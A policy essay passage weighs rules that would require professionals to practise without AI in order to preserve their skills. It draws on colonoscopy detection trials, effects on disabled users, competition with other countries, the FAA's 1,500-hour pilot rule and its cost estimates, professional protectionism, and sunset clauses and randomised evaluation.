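*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Across 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without it. But many adenomas never become cancer. A simulation suggested that using AI would prevent 11 cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 fewer cancers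 to 17 more. Using AI would also put 635 more of those patients into follow-up programmes with repeat examinations. The society's panel voted 13 to 6 to recommend AI and called the recommendation weak. Another international panel, working from the same evidence, weakly recommended against routine use.

Results vary a good deal around the average. Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, compared 16 systems using 48 trials and found that several systems raised detection. In a handful of the trials, though, doctors using AI found adenomas in slightly fewer patients. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a trial with ten examiners who each had more than ten years' experience. With AI, they found adenomas in 34.5 percent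 of patients, compared with 32.9 percent without it, and the difference was not significant.

The benefit may be larger for less experienced doctors. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, analysed results for 1,356 patients randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI at four hospitals in Taiwan. Overall, doctors found adenomas in 58.5 percent of patients with AI and 53.3 percent without, a difference narrowly short of statistical significance. Among junior doctors the figures were 58.0 and 47.9 percent. The extra growths were mostly tiny, and AI did not improve detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*,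 combined five trials and found that AI raised detection by 6.9 percentage points, again with no improvement for advanced adenomas. By that estimate, a trainee who did 200 examinations without AI would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients than with it.

These figures allow a rough calculation for a practice rule. Suppose a hospital's doctors do a fifth of their colonoscopies without AI. Those patients lose 8 points of detection, or 1.6 points averaged over everyone. Suppose also that the practice completely prevents a fall of 6 points in unaided detection, as large as the one in the Polish study. That helps only patients whose doctors have no AI available. Setting the two equal gives

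$$6q = 1.6(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of examinations for which the AI is down. The rule breaks even at $q \approx 0.21$, so the AI would have to be unavailable for about one examination in five. The result would be better if unskilled doctors also performed worse with AI, which is possible.

The Taiwanese trial provides a little evidence on the other side. The participating hospitals did about half the trial's examinations without AI, and the detection rate in that half held steady over nearly three years (52.9 percent early on and 53.7 percent later). Regular unaided work may have kept the doctors in practice. But the trial had no comparison group that used AI every time, so the doctors' skill might have held up without it.

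For now, uncertainty about the benefits of AI makes some unaided colonoscopies defensible. Teaching hospitals already accept a similar trade-off when juniors operate on patients whom a senior surgeon might treat slightly better. But patients should know about the trade-off and be able to refuse it, and the hospital should make up for any loss in care where it can. In two of the trials that Altal and colleagues reviewed, a trainee examined the bowel first and an expert then examined it again, which takes longer but can find what the trainee missed.

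If a future system clearly prevented deaths, withholding it from patients so that doctors could practise would be very hard to justify. Doctors would then have to practise on recordings and simulators, or give their own answer before seeing the system's. The ethical objection is therefore mainly to certain ways of practising, and it will apply to more of them as AI improves.

### People who depend on AI

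The output formula uses an average, which can hide large losses for particular people. For example, a deaf lawyer may follow meetings through AI captions. On an AI-free day, a colleague who is twice as productive with AI loses half a day's output, but the lawyer loses a full day's output if the day consists of meetings. The firm may then start to see the lawyer as less productive.

The firm could avoid this by defining "unaided" in terms of the skill it wants to preserve. Captions do none of the legal reasoning, so the lawyer can keep using them and still practise that skill. A blind analyst can likewise keep using image descriptions, unless the analyst's job is to interpret images. Exempting disabled staff from the rule would be worse, because they would have to disclose a condition and would miss the practice their colleagues get.

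Some people need AI to exercise the skill that the rule is meant to protect. After a stroke, someone may know what they want to write but need AI to put it into sentences. Making them draft without it would be cruel and pointless. If the firm only needs a backup for when AI is unavailable, it can rely on other people. A licensing examination is harder to adapt, because examiners must decide whether the job requires unaided writing or only sound judgement about what to write.

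Friction in AI products also burdens some people more than others. An extra message takes most people a few seconds, but somebody who types by moving their eyes might need half a minute. Forty extra messages a day would take that person twenty minutes. A setting that permanently removes the extra step would help, provided users didn't have to prove a disability to get it.

Other people depend on AI because they would otherwise have no help. A tenant who has recently arrived in the country and can't afford a lawyer may use a chatbot to answer an eviction notice. Without it, the tenant is more likely to miss the deadline than to become a better writer. Anyone designing measures aimed at private use therefore has to consider what people would do without AI.

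### Lost ground to rivals

A translation firm that loses 10 percent of its output to a practice rule has to charge about 11 percent more to earn the same per hour. Its customers can easily switch to a firm abroad that has no such rule, and they can't tell from the finished text how the translator worked. A government might preserve the skill of its country's translators for a few years and then see the work move abroad.

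The damage to a whole country would depend on whether the rule slowed its growth or only reduced its output once. In an economy growing by 2 percent a year, a single loss of 10 percent would put the country about five years behind where it would have been, and a loss of 0.8 percent would set it back about five months, but growth could then continue at the same rate. If the rule also covered the researchers who develop new products, the gap might widen every year.

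Competition is a weaker objection to the measures that looked most worthwhile above. Hospitals, courts and electricity grids mostly serve people nearby, so a rule requiring them to practise without AI won't drive their users abroad. Armies compete with foreign rivals, but those rivals may try to disable their AI, so armies have an unusually good reason to practise without it. For software and translation, an agreement among several countries would reduce the competitive disadvantage, though each country would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others.

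### A costly rule about experience

Governments have already required people to gain experience at great expense, with little proof that it helps. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York. U.S. airline captains already needed 1,500 hours of flying experience, and Congress responded to the crash with a law that led to the same requirement, with some exceptions, for first officers, who fly alongside the captain.

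The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put the cost of Congress's requirement at 6.4 billion dollars over twenty years, or 2.2 billion in present value. Under benefits, it listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The FAA found no measurable relationship between the requirement and accidents, because every captain already had 1,500 hours and so did the first officers in most of the accidents. Experience may still help, since many first officers who never crashed were experienced too, but the FAA's finding is a weak basis for such an expensive rule.

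The same document also added a much cheaper way to improve pilots' skills: a training programme on subjects such as stall recovery, manual flying and working as a crew. Later in 2013, the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* required airlines to give their pilots more training in manual flying and in recovering from stalls and upsets. The table shows the FAA's estimates for both, and those for the second rule are taken from AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*.

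| Requirement | Cost, millions of dollars | Safety benefit, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 hours and certificate for first officers | 6,374 | None identified |
| New training programme for airline pilots, and aircraft-specific qualification | 313 | 577 |
| Manual flying, stall recovery and other airline training | 354 | 689 |

These forecasts show how much cheaper it can be to teach a particular skill than to require more time on the job. Testing was cheaper still: the knowledge and practical tests accounted for only 30 million of the 6.4 billion dollars, less than half of one percent. Because the forecasts were made before the rules took effect, they don't show that the training prevented accidents.

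The hours are also a rough measure of what an airline pilot needs to know. Only 50 of them have to be in an aircraft with more than one engine. The FAA used its limited discretion to require fewer hours of pilots with military training or an aviation degree, which it expected to save $2 billion. AVweb's *What's True* points out that the rule would not have kept the crew of the Buffalo flight out of the cockpit, since both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours.

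The rule's defenders can point to the airlines' improved safety record since the crash. *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026) makes this case on behalf of the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union. But airlines also changed their training during that time, and Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* notes that no solid data tie the improvement to the hours. Only a handful of other countries have the same requirement. The Air Current, an aviation news site, suggests that the rule may have helped indirectly by giving pilots more power to push back. That is plausible, but a law could protect pilots who raise safety concerns without requiring new pilots to fly 1,500 hours.

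A quota of unaided work could go wrong in the same way. Employers would count the hours because hours are easy to count, and few people would ask whether the practice had any effect. The comparison isn't perfect, since Congress was deciding who could enter a job, not trying to keep experienced pilots from losing their skills. Regular practice does seem to help experienced pilots keep their skills, but no one has shown how many hours are enough for that either.

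### What regulators don't know

In 2010, Deborah Hersman, the chair of the board that investigates American air accidents, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on pilot experience that the board had studied crashes by pilots with many flight hours and by pilots with few. "We don't have any recommendations about the appropriate number of hours," she said, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Her board had years of accident reports to draw on, but a regulator deciding how many legal memos a lawyer should write without AI would have almost no evidence.

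The regulator also has to guess which skills will matter in twenty years. A list of essential engineering skills from 1970 might well have included using a slide rule. Companies and workers can't predict the future either, but they make many different guesses and can abandon the bad ones. A national rule makes everyone follow the same guess, and officials may be slow to admit it was wrong.

Uncertainty about which skills will be needed can be a reason to intervene. If a skill takes ten years to learn and hardly anyone else could teach it, paying a few practitioners to keep it up may be a cheap precaution. The government can stop paying them if the skill proves unnecessary, but it would have to rebuild a needed skill that it had let disappear. This argument supports keeping small groups in practice, but not protecting every skill that might conceivably be useful, because the small costs would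 add up.

### Professions that protect themselves

People who already have a skill are often the best judges of whether it is worth keeping, but they also gain if the law makes it scarce. The pilots' union includes the 1,500-hour rule in "ALPA Wins", a series about its successes in improving safety and its members' working lives. In 2022, Republic Airways asked the FAA to let it hire first officers from its own training programme with 750 flight hours. *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that regional airlines backed the request and pilot groups opposed it. The FAA refused, saying the change would reduce safety (Koenig, 2022).

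A longer route into the job limits the supply of pilots, which tends to raise their pay, while regional airlines save money if they can hire people sooner. Neither interest is evidence of who is right about safety, so the regulator should ask both sides for evidence and let neither set the number.

Rules against enfeeblement also give professions opportunities to restrict competition. An association of radiologists could propose that only its members may check an AI's readings, and that new members must first complete 5,000 unaided readings at a hospital the association approves. It might present these rules to the public as safety measures, while they made it harder for rival clinics and trainees to enter the field. In the worst case, the law would reserve work for radiologists that involves no skill anyone needs to preserve, as New Jersey law does for petrol attendants.

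An open test is harder to abuse. The regulator could let anyone take it, wherever they trained, and publish how the pass mark relates to results for patients. Radiologists would still help write the questions, but hospitals, patients and people from other professions should set the pass mark. Existing members should have to take the test too. If many experienced radiologists failed, either they would need more practice or the test would be measuring skills the job doesn't require.

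### Making mistakes cheaper

A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, can limit the damage from a mistaken rule. For example, a rule requiring radiologists to practice without AI might expire after five years unless unaided test scores had held up better where it applied. The burden of proof would fall on those who want to keep the rule. Professions could still lobby for renewal, so lawmakers should state in advance what result would justify it. Five years might also be too short for a rule about children, because its most important effects would appear much later.

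The government would need a control group to know whether the rule had worked. It could randomly assign forty hospitals to four practice requirements, from none to 20 percent of readings, and test the radiologists without AI before the trial and every year afterwards. It would also record how many patients each hospital treated and how many tumours it missed. Randomising patients, as the colonoscopy trials did, can measure the immediate effect of AI, but measuring how a year of practice changes a doctor requires randomising doctors or whole hospitals.

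Even a disappointing trial would be useful. If 5 percent practice preserved as much skill as 20 percent, and AI doubled output, choosing the lower requirement would save 7.5 percent of the affected workers' annual output. If none of the practice requirements made any difference, the government could drop the rule before it spread to other professions.

Some rules are too doubtful to be worth even a trial, and targeting by risk helps identify them. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects on work will be uneven and that policy should therefore be targeted and adaptive. For enfeeblement, the best targets are jobs in which a failure could cause serious harm within hours, the skill takes a long time to rebuild, and no simpler backup would do. Emergency radiology at a regional hospital probably qualifies, but copywriting at an advertising agency doesn't. The agency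 is still free to have its copywriters practise at its own expense.
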